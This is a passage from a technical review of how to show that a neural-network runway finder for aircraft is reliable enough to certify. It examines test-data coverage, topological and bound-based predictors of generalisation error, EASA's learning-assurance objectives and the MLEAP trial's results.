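They consider the last requirement the hardest to meet for computer vision, because nobody has a complete list of all possible images. It is easier to meet in aviation, where flight and weather records cover most approaches. Those records include visibility and time of day, but not dirt on the lens.

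### Conditions missing from the data

If a condition never appears in the tests, the network could fail every time that condition occurs, adding as much as the condition's share of use to the error probability. To claim an error probability of 1 in 100,000, a team therefore has to show that all missing conditions together make up less than 1 in 100,000 of use, or that the aircraft detects them and stops relying on the network.

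Engineers can look for gaps in the test data by dividing the operational design domain into combinations of parameters. The runway finder's domain might have six parameters (light, visibility, rain, runway surface, sun direction and distance), each with five bands. That gives 15,625 combinations, some of them impossible, so engineers often settle for covering every pair of values, such as dusk with a wet surface. There are 375 pairs, and each image covers 15 of them, so 25 well-chosen images can cover them all. But this coverage gives almost no information about how often the network fails, since 25 images without an error only show that the error probability is below about 11%.

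If the images are random draws from use, the team can also estimate how often future images will show a combination of conditions absent from the set. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of combinations that appear exactly once divided by the number of images. If 12 combinations appear once in 300,000 images, about 4 in 100,000 future images will show a new combination, which is already four times the claimed rate. The estimate covers only conditions that someone has defined, so it doesn't account for snow unless the bands for rain or surface, two of the six parameters, include it.

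Software tools automate some of these checks. IRT SystemX's *DQM* (2025) presents an open-source library that the French research institute developed with Atos and the CEA, and reports that Naval Group and the car-parts maker Valeo have integrated it into their methods. Chaouche, Randon and colleagues (2024), in *DQM*, distinguish metrics that describe a data set alone from those that also use a model's outputs. According to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *DQM-ML*, which documents the version now in preparation, the library measures several properties under names that promise more than the calculations deliver:

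- *Completeness* is the share of data fields that contain a value. It doesn't show whether every condition is present.
- *Representativeness* compares a variable with a uniform or normal distribution, using tests such as chi-squared and Kolmogorov–Smirnov. Visibility at real airports may follow neither.
- *Domain gap* measures the distance between two data sets, for instance training images and images from service. The user has to supply both.

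Such tests are also poor at detecting that rare conditions are missing. Suppose snow occurs on 1 approach in 10,000 and the test set has none. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, which here is at most 1 in 10,000. Even if the true distribution of use were known, the test would need about 185 million images to detect that difference. Counting snowy images would reveal the gap with 30,000 images, because a random sample of that size has only a 5% chance of containing none, but someone has to think of counting them. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, the guide to another toolkit, leaves representativeness to be judged from an analysis of recorded conditions and the user's knowledge of the domain. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* describes a European trial in which data completeness and representativeness were the first task.

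Topological coverage measures, such as the one Fakhouri and colleagues propose, can sometimes find gaps within the collected data without a list of conditions. For example, if a team has images at visibilities of 2 to 3 kilometres and 5 to 10 kilometres but none in between, persistent homology may show two clusters that join only at a large distance. The method can't show that snow is missing if nobody photographed any, and a gap it does find may reflect the conditions themselves rather than missing data, like the hole inside the ring of thirty points. In both cases the team has to consult the design domain or a log of use, which would often let it count the missing conditions directly. Topological measures therefore mainly describe the data already collected, though they may still help with thinly covered conditions that a table of parameters doesn't include, such as an odd reflection.

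### Evidence an applicant could offer

Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that developers can make image test sets representative in most domains, however large, and recommend examining how a network reaches its decisions instead. They calculate that a test on half of all possible images could be no more precise than a test on 100 random ones, if the correlation between an image's inclusion and the network's accuracy on it were 0.1. The calculation shows that size can't make up for biased selection, but nobody has measured that correlation for a planned test campaign. They accept that random samples are possible in some settings. For example, all the X-rays that one hospital takes in a year could serve as a random sample for that hospital, if its X-rays change little from year to year.

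An aircraft maker can similarly install the camera and the network on aircraft already in service, leave the network disconnected from the controls, and draw approaches at random from their flights. It should fix the sampling plan beforehand and account for every approach drawn. Suppose 30 of 300,000 recordings are unusable. If they failed at random, this hardly matters, but ice on the lens could spoil a recording and also cause the network to err. Counting all 30 as errors raises the bound from 1 in 100,000 to about 14 in 100,000.

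The applicant could then calculate the bound with results grouped by approach, by day and by airport, and claim only the weakest of the three. Testing on airports kept out of training would give a separate figure for new airports. The applicant could also report how many label disagreements reviewers examined and how it checked the cases where labels agreed.

A reliability claim can also allow for changes in operating conditions. If 600,000 independent approaches produce no error, the claim of 1 in 100,000 holds as long as no condition becomes more than twice as common as it was in the test. Operators can check this using weather and flight records. A camera knocked out of position would not show up in those records, so operators would also have to regularly compare the network's output with the surveyed position of a runway.

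## Whether topological measures predict error

Collecting and labelling 600,000 independent approaches would take years, so researchers have looked for ways to judge a network without a test set. One idea is that the network's error on new images can be predicted from the shape of its activity, or of the path its weights follow during training.

These researchers try to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same distribution:

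$$G_S(w)=\mathcal{R}(w)-\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_S(w)$$

Here *w* stands for the network's weights, R̂ for its error on the training set *S*, and R for its error on new data. A large network can memorise its training images, so a low training error is weak evidence of a low error on new data. If the runway finder makes no errors on its training images, the gap is its error rate on new ones.

How accurate a prediction must be depends on its use. A developer choosing between two networks only needs to know which has the smaller generalization gap. Estimating the average error also requires an accurate value for the size of the gap. A certifier of a high-criticality function needs an upper limit on rare errors at a stated confidence level.

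### Loops among the neurons

Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, predicted the gap from the way a network's units respond together:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the output of every unit.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of units, and treat strongly correlated units as close together.
3. Apply persistent homology to find the scales at which loops of units appear and vanish.
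4. Average the life of the loops (the difference between the two scales) and their midlife (the midpoint).
5. Fit a linear formula that turns these two averages into a gap, using networks whose gap is known.

For example, let the distance between two units be 1 minus their correlation. Four units form a ring in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.6 and opposite units have a correlation of 0.3. The loop appears at a distance of 0.4 and vanishes at 0.7, so its life is 0.3 and its midlife is 0.55.

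Corneanu and colleagues tested this on recognising objects, recognising facial movements and labelling every pixel in a scene. For object recognition, they trained six designs with several learning rates and amounts of data, but they don't state the total number of networks. The correlation with the gap averaged −0.76 for life and 0.82 for midlife. Predicted test performance was off by an average of 8.45 percentage points for object recognition, 5.52 for facial movements and 4.60 for pixel labelling. When they left a whole data set out of the fit, the mean error reached 22.5 points for one design.

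Corneanu and colleagues say this is as accurate as measuring the error on a labelled test set, which is hard to accept. Accuracy is hardest to measure when a network classifies half of all images correctly. Even then, someone who labels about two dozen random images and counts the correct answers will be off by only about 8.45 percentage points on average. They also did not compare their predictor with any other, and fitting it requires test results from other networks.

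Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022) provided the missing comparison in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*. They extended the method to larger networks by sampling 2,000 training images and 3,000 units at a time, favouring the units that responded most strongly. They used 150 trained networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation. For each task, they fitted a linear formula on half of the networks and tested it on the other half.

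The table gives the coefficient of determination, R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average gap, and negative for predictions less accurate than that.

| Predictor | 96 networks, CIFAR-10 photographs | 54 networks, SVHN house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Topological summary | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Always Generalize: robustness to altered images | 0.97 | 0.89 |
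| Interpex: consistency of internal responses | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| BrAIn: graph of internal responses | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The other three predictors won the competition, and the topological one ranked second of the four on both tasks. On the photographs, it scored far below a method that simply checks how well a network performs on altered images. The topological scores are also somewhat inflated, because Ballester and colleagues tried 33 combinations of summaries and reported the best for each task. Another topological measure did worse in the competition itself. *Fractal Dimension Generalization Measure* (2020) compared the complexity of a network's decision boundary with that of its data, and reported that this measure was not competitive with the best entries.

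The high score on house numbers may partly reflect the networks' depth. Ballester and colleagues found that the summaries clearly separate networks by number of layers, and that depth strongly influences the gap. They did see a consistent pattern among networks of equal depth, but they didn't compare the summaries with a formula based on depth alone, which would require no topology.

Even an R² of 0.93 leaves an error that is large by a certifier's standards. If the networks' gaps have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the typical prediction error is about 1.3 points, which is about 1,300 times the target of 1 in 100,000.

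### A measure that follows training

Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set*, derived a topological measure from a network's weights, without using any data. They treated the network as a graph whose links are its weights, computed a persistence diagram after every training step, and measured the distance between consecutive diagrams. They then compared the running total of these distances with the accuracy on held-out data.

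The paper's main experiments varied five settings, such as layer size and learning rate, with five values each and five repetitions. This gave about 125 training runs for each of six combinations of data and network type. The mean correlations were 0.89 for handwritten digits, 0.82 and 0.84 for simple networks on two sets of photographs, and 0.62 for news articles. The other two combinations used networks with convolutional layers, which the method can't represent and which stayed frozen. Their mean correlations were 0.42 and 0.61. The paper's text puts all the means above 0.8, but three of the six in its table are lower.

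Correlations like these are easy to get, because a running total can only rise, and accuracy usually rises during training too. Suppose the gap between accuracy and its final value shrinks by 18% from each measurement to the next. Over 20 measurements, as in the paper, the numbers 1 to 20 would then have a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy. None of the six mean correlations is higher. Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues compared runs with different input orders as a control, but reported no baseline of this kind. They suggest a time-series analysis as a better test of how the two curves move together.

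The result may still help a developer see when training has stabilised, but it doesn't give an error rate, and Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues offer no formula for calculating one. They criticise Corneanu and colleagues' formula because its errors are too large for practical use and fitting it requires some of the test data it is supposed to replace.

### The shape of the training path

Each training step changes the weights a little, so training traces a path through a space with one dimension per weight. After the training error levels off, the path keeps moving around the same area. Several groups have proposed that a more complicated path means a larger gap between training error and error on new data.

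They measure complexity with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the recorded points. The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 need three links of length 1, for a total length of 3. In persistent homology, three clusters vanish at scale 1, one for each link, so the two methods give the same information about clusters.

The persistent homology dimension, a type of fractal dimension, describes how the total length grows as points are added. If the length for *n* points grows in proportion to *n*ᵐ, the dimension is 1/(1 − *m*). For points along a line, the length soon becomes constant, so *m* is 0 and the dimension is 1. For points scattered over a square, the length grows with √*n*, so *m* is ½ and the dimension is 2.

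In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) tested whether this dimension predicts the gap. They repeated an earlier experiment with six learning rates (the size of each training step) and six batch sizes (the number of examples used per step), giving 36 combinations for each network. They measured distances on the path both directly between the weights and by how much the loss on the training examples differs.

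The table gives rank correlations with the gap. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

| Network and data | Dimension, weight distance | Dimension, loss distance | Size of the weights | Learning rate ÷ batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST digits | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
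| 7 layers, MNIST digits | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

The dimension usually ranks the networks fairly well, but the size of the final weights ranks them better every time. Its correlation changes sign between house prices and images, so a developer would have to know in advance whether a larger value is better or worse. On the image tasks, two settings that the developer chose before training predict the order almost perfectly.

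The last column also suggests that the dimension may only reflect the learning rate. If a higher learning rate lowers both the dimension and the gap, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Tan and colleagues therefore held the batch size fixed and controlled statistically for the learning rate. For most batch sizes, the learning rate could explain why the dimension based on weight distance was correlated with the gap. The loss-based dimension more often remained correlated with the gap after this adjustment, but a further test on MNIST found both dimensions independent of the gap once the training settings were taken into account.

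They also tested the dimension on networks where it should follow the gap if it captures something real. Starting training from deliberately bad weights produces networks with a larger gap, but for some designs the dimension was no higher. The dimension also did not follow the gap when they varied network width. This is strong evidence against using the dimension to compare networks trained in different ways.

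Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, abandoned the dimension for a different reason. A real training run visits a finite number of points, and any finite set has dimension 0. They instead used the length of the minimum spanning tree itself and a quantity they call positive magnitude.

Magnitude is roughly the number of points that are distinguishable at a chosen scale *s*. Each point *a* gets a weight *β(a)*, chosen so that for every point

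$$\sum_{b} e^{-s\,\rho(a,b)}\,\beta(b)=1$$

where *ρ* is the distance between two points. The magnitude is the sum of the weights, and positive magnitude leaves out any negative ones. For two points at distance *d* it is 2/(1 + e⁻ˢᵈ). This gives 1.05 if *sd* is 0.1, so the points count almost as one, and 1.99 if *sd* is 5.

Andreeva and colleagues tested both measures on image transformers and graph networks. They took an already trained network and trained it for 5,000 more steps with each of 36 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The table gives an average of rank correlations, each calculated by changing only one of the two settings, with distances based on the training loss.

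| Network and data | Fractal dimension | Tree length | Positive magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GraphSage, MNIST | −0.27 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

A value of 0.81 means the tree length puts about nine in ten pairs of networks in the right order, and 0.58 means about four in five. Both are large improvements on the fractal dimension, whose poor results here agree with Tan and colleagues' criticism.

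However, tree length could just be an indirect measure of the learning rate. If only the learning rate varies, any measure that tracks it will score well. The main comparison covers only topological measures, so it doesn't show whether tree length helps predict error once the training settings or the size of the weights are known. So far the evidence supports ranking variants of one network on one task, which may help a developer choose settings, but a certifier usually has one finished network to assess and no variants to compare it with.

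### What the theorem guarantees

Andreeva and colleagues also proved that the tree length limits the gap. Their theorem is a generalisation bound, and it covers every setting of the weights on the recorded part of the path. With probability at least 1 − *ζ*, the largest gap is at most

$$2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1+K E)}{n}}+\frac{2B}{\sqrt n}+3B\sqrt{\frac{I_\infty+\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *B* is the largest possible loss and *E* is the tree length. *K* is 4*L*√*n*/*B*, where *L* limits how fast the loss can change with distance on the path. If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, *B* is 1. If the distance is also based on that loss, *L* is 1.

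The total mutual information, *I*∞, measures how much the training path depends on the training data. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025), which applies similar bounds to generative models, defines it using the probability that a given combination of data and path occurs, divided by what that probability would be if the two were unrelated. The definition takes the largest such ratio over all possible combinations. On the logarithmic scale the bound uses, the term is 0 if the path doesn't depend on the data.

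But training is supposed to make the weights depend on the data. If the path contained just one bit of information about each training image, *I*∞ would be about 0.69*n*, and the last term would be 177%. More data would not shrink the term, because *I*∞ would grow in proportion to *n*. Andreeva and colleagues know of no way to calculate the term for a real network, so they say their bounds are not fully computable. They aimed to show a correlation with the gap rather than estimate its size.

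Even without this term, the bound is far too loose for a certifier. The middle term, 2/√*n*, doesn't depend on the path, so the bound is at least that large for every network. Reducing that term to 1 in 100,000 takes 40 billion training examples. By comparison, about 300,000 independent tests without failure support the same error level at 95% confidence.

The bound's other terms make the comparison worse. If the tree length is 1 and the mutual information is 0, the full bound takes about 2.9 trillion examples to reach 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the bound is 5.8%, whereas 50,000 tests without failure would support a bound of about 0.006%.

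The gap between the two methods widens as the target gets stricter. To support an error rate ten times lower, the zero-failure bound needs ten times as many tests, but a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* needs a hundred times as many examples. The theorem also requires independent training examples, so 3,000 recordings of 100 nearly identical frames each would count as about 3,000 examples, not 300,000, and the middle term would be 3.7%.

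The theorem needs no labelled images beyond those used for training. It also covers thousands of weight settings at once, but this helps a certifier little because the aircraft will use only one frozen setting.

### Replacing mutual information with stability

In *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025) removed the mutual information term. This is almost certainly the same paper as *Mutual Information Free Topological Generalization Bounds via Stability* (2025), since both list the same six authors in the same order, and the code for the first is stored under an abbreviation of the second title.

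Stability describes how much the training path would change if the developers replaced some of the training examples. Suppose they replace *J* examples and train again with the same random choices. The training is stable with parameter *β* if every point on the old path has a counterpart on the new one whose loss on any input differs by at most *βJ* on average. A small *β* means no single example has much influence on the result, so the network can't have memorised much about any of them.

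For a path with *T* points, the simplest version of their bound on the average worst gap is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{J}}+2J\beta$$

One can choose the value of *J* that gives the lowest total. A larger *J* decreases the first term and increases the second. Tuci and colleagues estimated *β* by replacing 50 training examples, retraining, and comparing the losses on 500 held-out inputs. The table gives their results for a batch size of 64.

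| Network | Learning rate | Estimated *β* | Measured worst gap | Calculated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 10⁻⁴ | 4.72 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.2% | 104.4% |
| ViT | 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.2% | 68.5% |
| GraphSage | 10⁻⁴ | 2.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5% | 75.6% |
| GraphSage | 10⁻⁵ | 0.64 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6% | 47.8% |

The bounds are about ten times the measured gaps, and one is 104.4%, above the maximum possible error rate of 100%. Some of the looseness may be avoidable. The 104.4% bound matches the formula with *J* at 50, and raising *J* to about 240 would lower it to 68%, unless some other restriction rules out that value.

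These figures don't depend on the path's topology, because the formula uses only the number of points on the path, which was 500 in this experiment. Tuci and colleagues also prove versions of the bound that use tree length and positive magnitude, but the calculated bounds don't show whether those do better. In separate experiments, tree length tended to rise with the gap, although the correlation was weaker for larger training sets.

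The guarantee is also weaker than the one it replaces because it holds only for the average over many training sets and runs, so a particular runway finder could have a much larger gap. Tuci and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of *β* is optimistic, because 500 held-out inputs are too few to find the largest change in loss over all possible inputs.

More data lowers the bound even more slowly than in the earlier case. If *β* falls in proportion to 1/*n*, the bound falls in proportion to 1/∛*n*, so lowering it tenfold takes a thousand times as much data. Lowering it from 47.8% to 1 in 100,000 would take about 100 trillion times as many training examples.

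Work on tighter theory continues. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) study training with large learning rates in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*. At these rates, the weights never settle at one point and small differences between two runs can grow. They prove a bound based on the "sharpness dimension", which they calculate from how strongly a training step stretches or shrinks the space of weights in each direction. The bound could explain why networks with millions of weights generalise at all, but that is a different task from showing that one network errs on fewer than 1 image in 100,000.

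### New images from a different distribution

All these predictions concern new data from the same distribution as the training data. Once the weights are frozen, a value calculated from the training images or the training path stays the same wherever the aircraft flies, even if a camera is knocked out of position.

A measure can be used to detect unfamiliar images only if it is calculated from the images themselves, as the trust score is. Correlations between units could also work, because calculating them doesn't require labeled images. An operator could compute the loops for a month of images from service and compare them with the loops from training.

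One result from Ballester and colleagues suggests that this signal may be too weak. They recalculated the persistence diagrams using test images from one class at a time. For the most and least accurate networks, most of these diagrams resembled the diagrams for all classes together. This helps in predicting the gap, because the mix of classes hardly matters. But if the diagram barely changes when nine of ten classes are removed, it is unlikely to reveal snow that appears on 1 approach in 10,000.

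## What regulators ask for and what their trials found

Regulators want to know whether test data represent operating conditions and whether a network will perform as well on new data as it did in training. They have not decided which methods can show this. In Europe, EASA has published its expectations for applicants and has overseen a two-year trial of methods that might meet them.

### The European objectives

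EASA set out its expectations in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper covers Level 1, machine learning that assists a person, and Level 2, machine learning that works in a team with one. It leaves Level 3, advanced automation, for later. A runway finder that draws a box on the pilot's display would fall under Level 1, while one that lands the aircraft unsupervised would presumably fall under Level 3. The paper describes its objectives as usable, but not as definitive guidance. EASA can still apply them to an aircraft through a Certification Review Item, a formal document for one certification project.

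Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down one side from requirements to code, then up the other, checking each result against the step opposite. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which gives the W-shaped learning-assurance process. For the runway finder, it would go roughly as follows:

1. Derive the network's requirements from those of the aircraft, and define the operational design domain.
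2. Collect and label the images, and check them against written quality requirements.
3. Choose the network's design, the training method and the measures of performance.
4. Train the network, using separate validation images to monitor progress.
5. Evaluate the trained network on a test set.
6. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion can change its outputs.
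7. Check the data and the training independently, then verify the network against its requirements.

The W shape came from an earlier partnership between EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, which published its first report in 2020. That report also classified theorems that bound the generalisation gap, and a second, in 2021, dealt with putting a trained network into service. EASA still uses the partnership's visual landing guidance system, which is similar to the runway finder, as an example in the concept paper.

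EASA (2024) lists the objectives most relevant to reliability in slides for its AI Days conference:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the operational design domain |
| DM-07, DM-08 | Check the data against their quality requirements, and confirm that the design domain and data sets are appropriate |
| LM-04 | Provide quantifiable generalisation guarantees |
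| LM-09 | Evaluate the trained model on the test set |
| LM-14 | Use the test set to verify the expected generalisation bounds |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model |
| LM-13 | Verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions |

The quality requirements include completeness and representativeness. A data set is complete if it sufficiently covers the design domain, and representative if its key characteristics are distributed as they are in use. A data set with one image for each combination of weather, light and runway surface could be complete but not representative, while a random sample of 3,000 approaches could be representative but incomplete because it included none in snow.

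LM-04 and LM-14 are hard to satisfy together in a useful way. Suppose a theorem guarantees that the runway finder errs on fewer than 1 image in 1,000. Verifying this takes about 3,000 independent test images without an error, and those images support the same claim without the theorem. If the theorem guarantees a much lower error rate, the same test set is too small to verify it. A theorem could still help a team decide before training how much data to collect.

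### From guidance to rules

In November 2025, EASA took a first step towards formal rules with NPA 2025-07, a proposal that turned the concept paper's objectives into draft specifications with means of compliance. The public could comment until February 2026. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the specifications to individual fields such as aircraft design and air traffic management. Neither proposal is binding until EASA adopts a final decision.

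The detailed methods were supposed to come largely from industry, through the joint standard SAE ARP6983, known in Europe as EUROCAE ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues said this standard was planned for mid-2026 and limited to assurance levels C and D. An applicant whose runway finder could cause a catastrophic or hazardous failure would therefore find no agreed method in the standard's first edition.

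The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that continue to learn. The agency wants to begin with uses where a failure would do little harm. The roadmap also relies on industry standards, which makes the FAA's complaint about the joint standard more significant. If the agency wants more evaluation of the finished product, applicants will need test evidence as well as thorough documentation of the W-shaped development process.

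### The MLEAP trial

The trial, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the European Union to identify concrete means of compliance with the learning-assurance objectives. Airbus Protect, a safety consultancy, worked with LNE, the French national testing laboratory, and Numalis, which makes software for analysing neural networks. Their conclusions are their own and do not bind EASA.

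They worked on three aviation applications. In the table, word error rate is the number of words the system gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number spoken.

| Application | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' speech | 10% word error rate | Excellent on Airbus's own recordings, poor on recordings from other sources |
| Finding dents and lightning strikes in photographs of aircraft | 95% accuracy | 61.91% for dents, 41% for lightning strikes |
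| Replacing the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system | 100% accuracy | Good, but below 100% |

The speech result shows why the source of the test data matters. Airbus had trained its model on recordings from a few French airports, and the consortium suspected that the model had overfitted to those airports, including their microphones and background noise. A certifier who saw only the result on Airbus's recordings would have had no reason to expect worse performance elsewhere.

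The lightning-strike data set contained too few photographs of strikes, only 37, of which three were for testing. Even if a detector made no errors on three independent photographs, the zero-failure bound would only put its error probability below 63% at 95% confidence.

### Nine ways to judge a data set

The first part of the trial dealt with completeness and representativeness. The consortium found more than 80 methods, selected about 20 for further testing, and presented results for nine. Most needed programming work before anyone could use them, and the consortium never applied some of them to the aviation data.

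One of the more direct methods looks for combinations of conditions with too few examples. Suppose a team has 10,000 runway images, including 400 at dusk, 900 of wet runways and 12 of wet runways at dusk, and wants at least 50 for each condition and combination. The method reports "wet at dusk" because each condition has enough images but the combination doesn't. It leaves out narrower combinations such as "wet at dusk in haze", which necessarily fall short too, so developers get a short list of images to collect.

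The method works best when a few recorded categories describe each image, and the result depends on the chosen threshold.

Principal component analysis needs no categories. It plots the data along the directions in which they vary most. The consortium expected a complete and representative data set to look evenly spread in this plot. The ACAS Xu tables were a useful check because they are known to be complete. Their plot showed regular patterns and a strong imbalance between manoeuvres, which left the consortium unsure whether the data were representative.

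The plot of the inspection photographs was even harder to interpret. After the team added altered copies of the photographs, the plot became denser but covered a smaller area. The consortium took the higher density to mean greater completeness and the smaller area to mean lower representativeness. But by its own definitions, completeness concerns how much of the domain the data cover, so a smaller area should suggest lower completeness. A certifier can hardly accept the plot as a measurement if specialists can read it in opposite ways.

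Other methods measured how a trained network responds to the data. The trend in neuron coverage did not change after the team added altered photographs, so the consortium concluded that the network had learned nothing from them. A set of measures based on the network's internal features gave clearer results for handwritten digits than for damage detection, probably because the measures suit classifiers. To compare the meaning of speech recordings, the consortium tried four ways of turning them into vectors, but none captured meaning.

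Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding suspicious data, was more useful for routine data cleaning. It flagged 284 of 3,659 training photographs of dents as blurred and 143 as near-duplicates. Removing near-duplicates from a test set would bring its size closer to the number of independent images it contains. But Cleanlab's search for wrong labels depends on already having a good model, and people still have to inspect what it finds.

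The MLEAP Consortium's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), lists more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, from the network's design to the quality of labelling. None of the tested methods isolated even a subset of them. The consortium found the results encouraging but says that all the methods remain "fuzzy" and need expert analysis. It also says that better software alone won't solve the problem, because an objective estimate requires already knowing the operational profile, the full range and distribution of what the system will encounter, which is what the team was trying to check.

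The consortium also found that completeness and representativeness conflict, because developers must over-represent rare cases for a network to learn them. A team can avoid much of this conflict by over-representing conditions such as haze and snow in the training images while drawing the test images at random from operational use.

None of the nine methods was topological. The MLEAP Consortium's survey describes a geometric measure of variety, which treats each image as a vector with one dimension per pixel and calculates the volume that the vectors span. Two nearly identical images span almost no area, so duplicates add little. The measure could help a team choose varied images, but it ignores whether the network classifies them correctly. The topological coverage method that Fakhouri and colleagues published in the same year also considers the classifier. It would be a natural candidate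 for a similar trial because it addresses the gap that the consortium found hard to measure.

### Bounds that work for small networks

The second part of the trial tested generalisation bounds as a way of meeting LM-04. The consortium selected more than a dozen bounds from several theories. Some depend on the complexity of the network, and others on the stability of the training process or how the weights change during training. The team calculated the bounds before training, to see whether they could help in choosing a design, and again for the finished network.

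Before training, the bounds were too loose to be informative for networks with very many weights. After training they were tighter, but still too loose to give useful assurance for deep networks. Some were tight for small networks with a lot of data. The MLEAP Consortium concludes that bounds can increase confidence in moderately sized networks, but that the results for deep ones are inconclusive. It also warns that some measures based on the size of the weights fall as the generalisation gap grows, when they should rise. Tan and colleagues found the same on image tasks.

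ACAS Xu is well suited to a tight bound because its tables contain about 600 million possible inputs, divided among 45 fairly small networks, or about 13 million per network. But a bound that is tight by the usual standards can still be too loose for a certifier. Hoeffding's inequality, which supplies one term in many such bounds, gives about 3 in 10,000 for 13 million independent examples at 95% confidence. That is about 30 times the target of 1 in 100,000 that Ledinot and colleagues set.

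A bound is also less necessary for ACAS Xu than in most cases. If a computer takes ten microseconds per input, it can compare the networks with every entry in the tables in under two hours. Engineers then wouldn't need to estimate the error on the entries, though they would still have to deal with real aircraft positions that fall between them. The runway finder has no such table, so a bound is much more important there, but a useful one is much less likely because the network is probably deep.

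All these bounds limit an average loss. The consortium notes that a figure such as 95% accuracy does not show how the errors in the other 5% of cases are distributed, or whether monitoring elsewhere in the system could handle them. It recommends supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation, conformal prediction and an analysis of the errors.

### Proofs around individual inputs

The third part examined stability and robustness. In EASA's usage, a network is stable if small changes to an ordinary input change its output only a little, and robust if it keeps working under adverse conditions such as blur. The consortium expected LM-12, which covers the trained model's stability, to be the easiest of the three objectives to meet. It expected LM-11, which covers the stability of training, to be the hardest, because little research existed.

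One experiment used a network that detects craters in images linked to the Rosetta space mission. The network was right on more than 95% of ordinary images. The consortium then used two formal methods to prove that the network's answer would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to one or two brightness levels. One method encloses the possible outputs in geometric shapes called zonotopes, and the other uses polytopes.

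| Method | Proved stable at ±1 level | Proved stable at ±2 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 1,129 of 1,312 images (86%) | 72 of 1,312 (5%) |
| Polytopes | 1,212 of 1,312 images (92%) | 157 of 1,312 (12%) |

The proofs may have failed only because the approximation was loose, as with Meyer's intervals, so the sharp drop doesn't necessarily mean that the network is fragile. The consortium left the question open and suggested searching for altered images that change the network's answer. Only such an image would show a certifier that the network has a fault.

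Even a successful proof covers only slight variations of one image. A photograph of the same crater in different light could lie far outside every proved region. The MLEAP Consortium says that most of the properties that engineers can currently verify are local in this sense, with exceptions where the input has few dimensions. Vidot's braking-distance network is one such exception.

Stability can also be a poor guide to accuracy. To test the stability of training, the consortium removed progressively more of the data used to adapt the damage detector. For one class of dent, accuracy held steady until three quarters of the data were gone. For another, it stayed at about 0.1, too low to be useful, until 55% were gone, then rose suddenly before falling. Blur and changes in brightness also seemed to reduce accuracy less for the second class than for the first, probably because it was much lower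 to begin with.

In a trial on recorded heartbeats, unusual stability values helped the team find wrong labels. The EASA slides recommend measuring stability at each training example, looking for outliers and correcting their labels where necessary. This is a more modest use than proving reliability, but it directly improves the evidence that later tests depend on.

In the speech experiments, the consortium judged that speeding up recordings, which tests only one kind of disturbance, was not enough to show robustness for air traffic control. It wanted more realistic disturbances and more recordings from outside sources, although those recordings might be biased too. Having people judge the results would help, but would add some subjectivity.

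The consortium recommends combining methods. Statistical tests are relatively easy to run once the right data exist, and formal proofs give firmer results over small regions. Field trials and expert judgement require a working system and give less confidence, so the consortium suggests they may suit low-criticality functions. It does not offer a formula for combining the results of these methods into an error probability per inference.

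### Practice in other sectors

Road and space standards also leave developers considerable freedom. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 for road vehicles, calls for a safety argument supported by evidence about the data, development and tests. It extends existing car standards on faults and on hazards that arise without a fault. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization published a machine-learning handbook in 2024, but its handbooks are only advisory.

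British nuclear practice gives statistical testing a clearer role. For computer-based safety systems, the regulator wants evidence of excellent development and, separately, independent checks of the finished system, which can include statistical tests. This is practical partly because the guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cited set a floor of 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Aviation has no such floor for its most critical functions.

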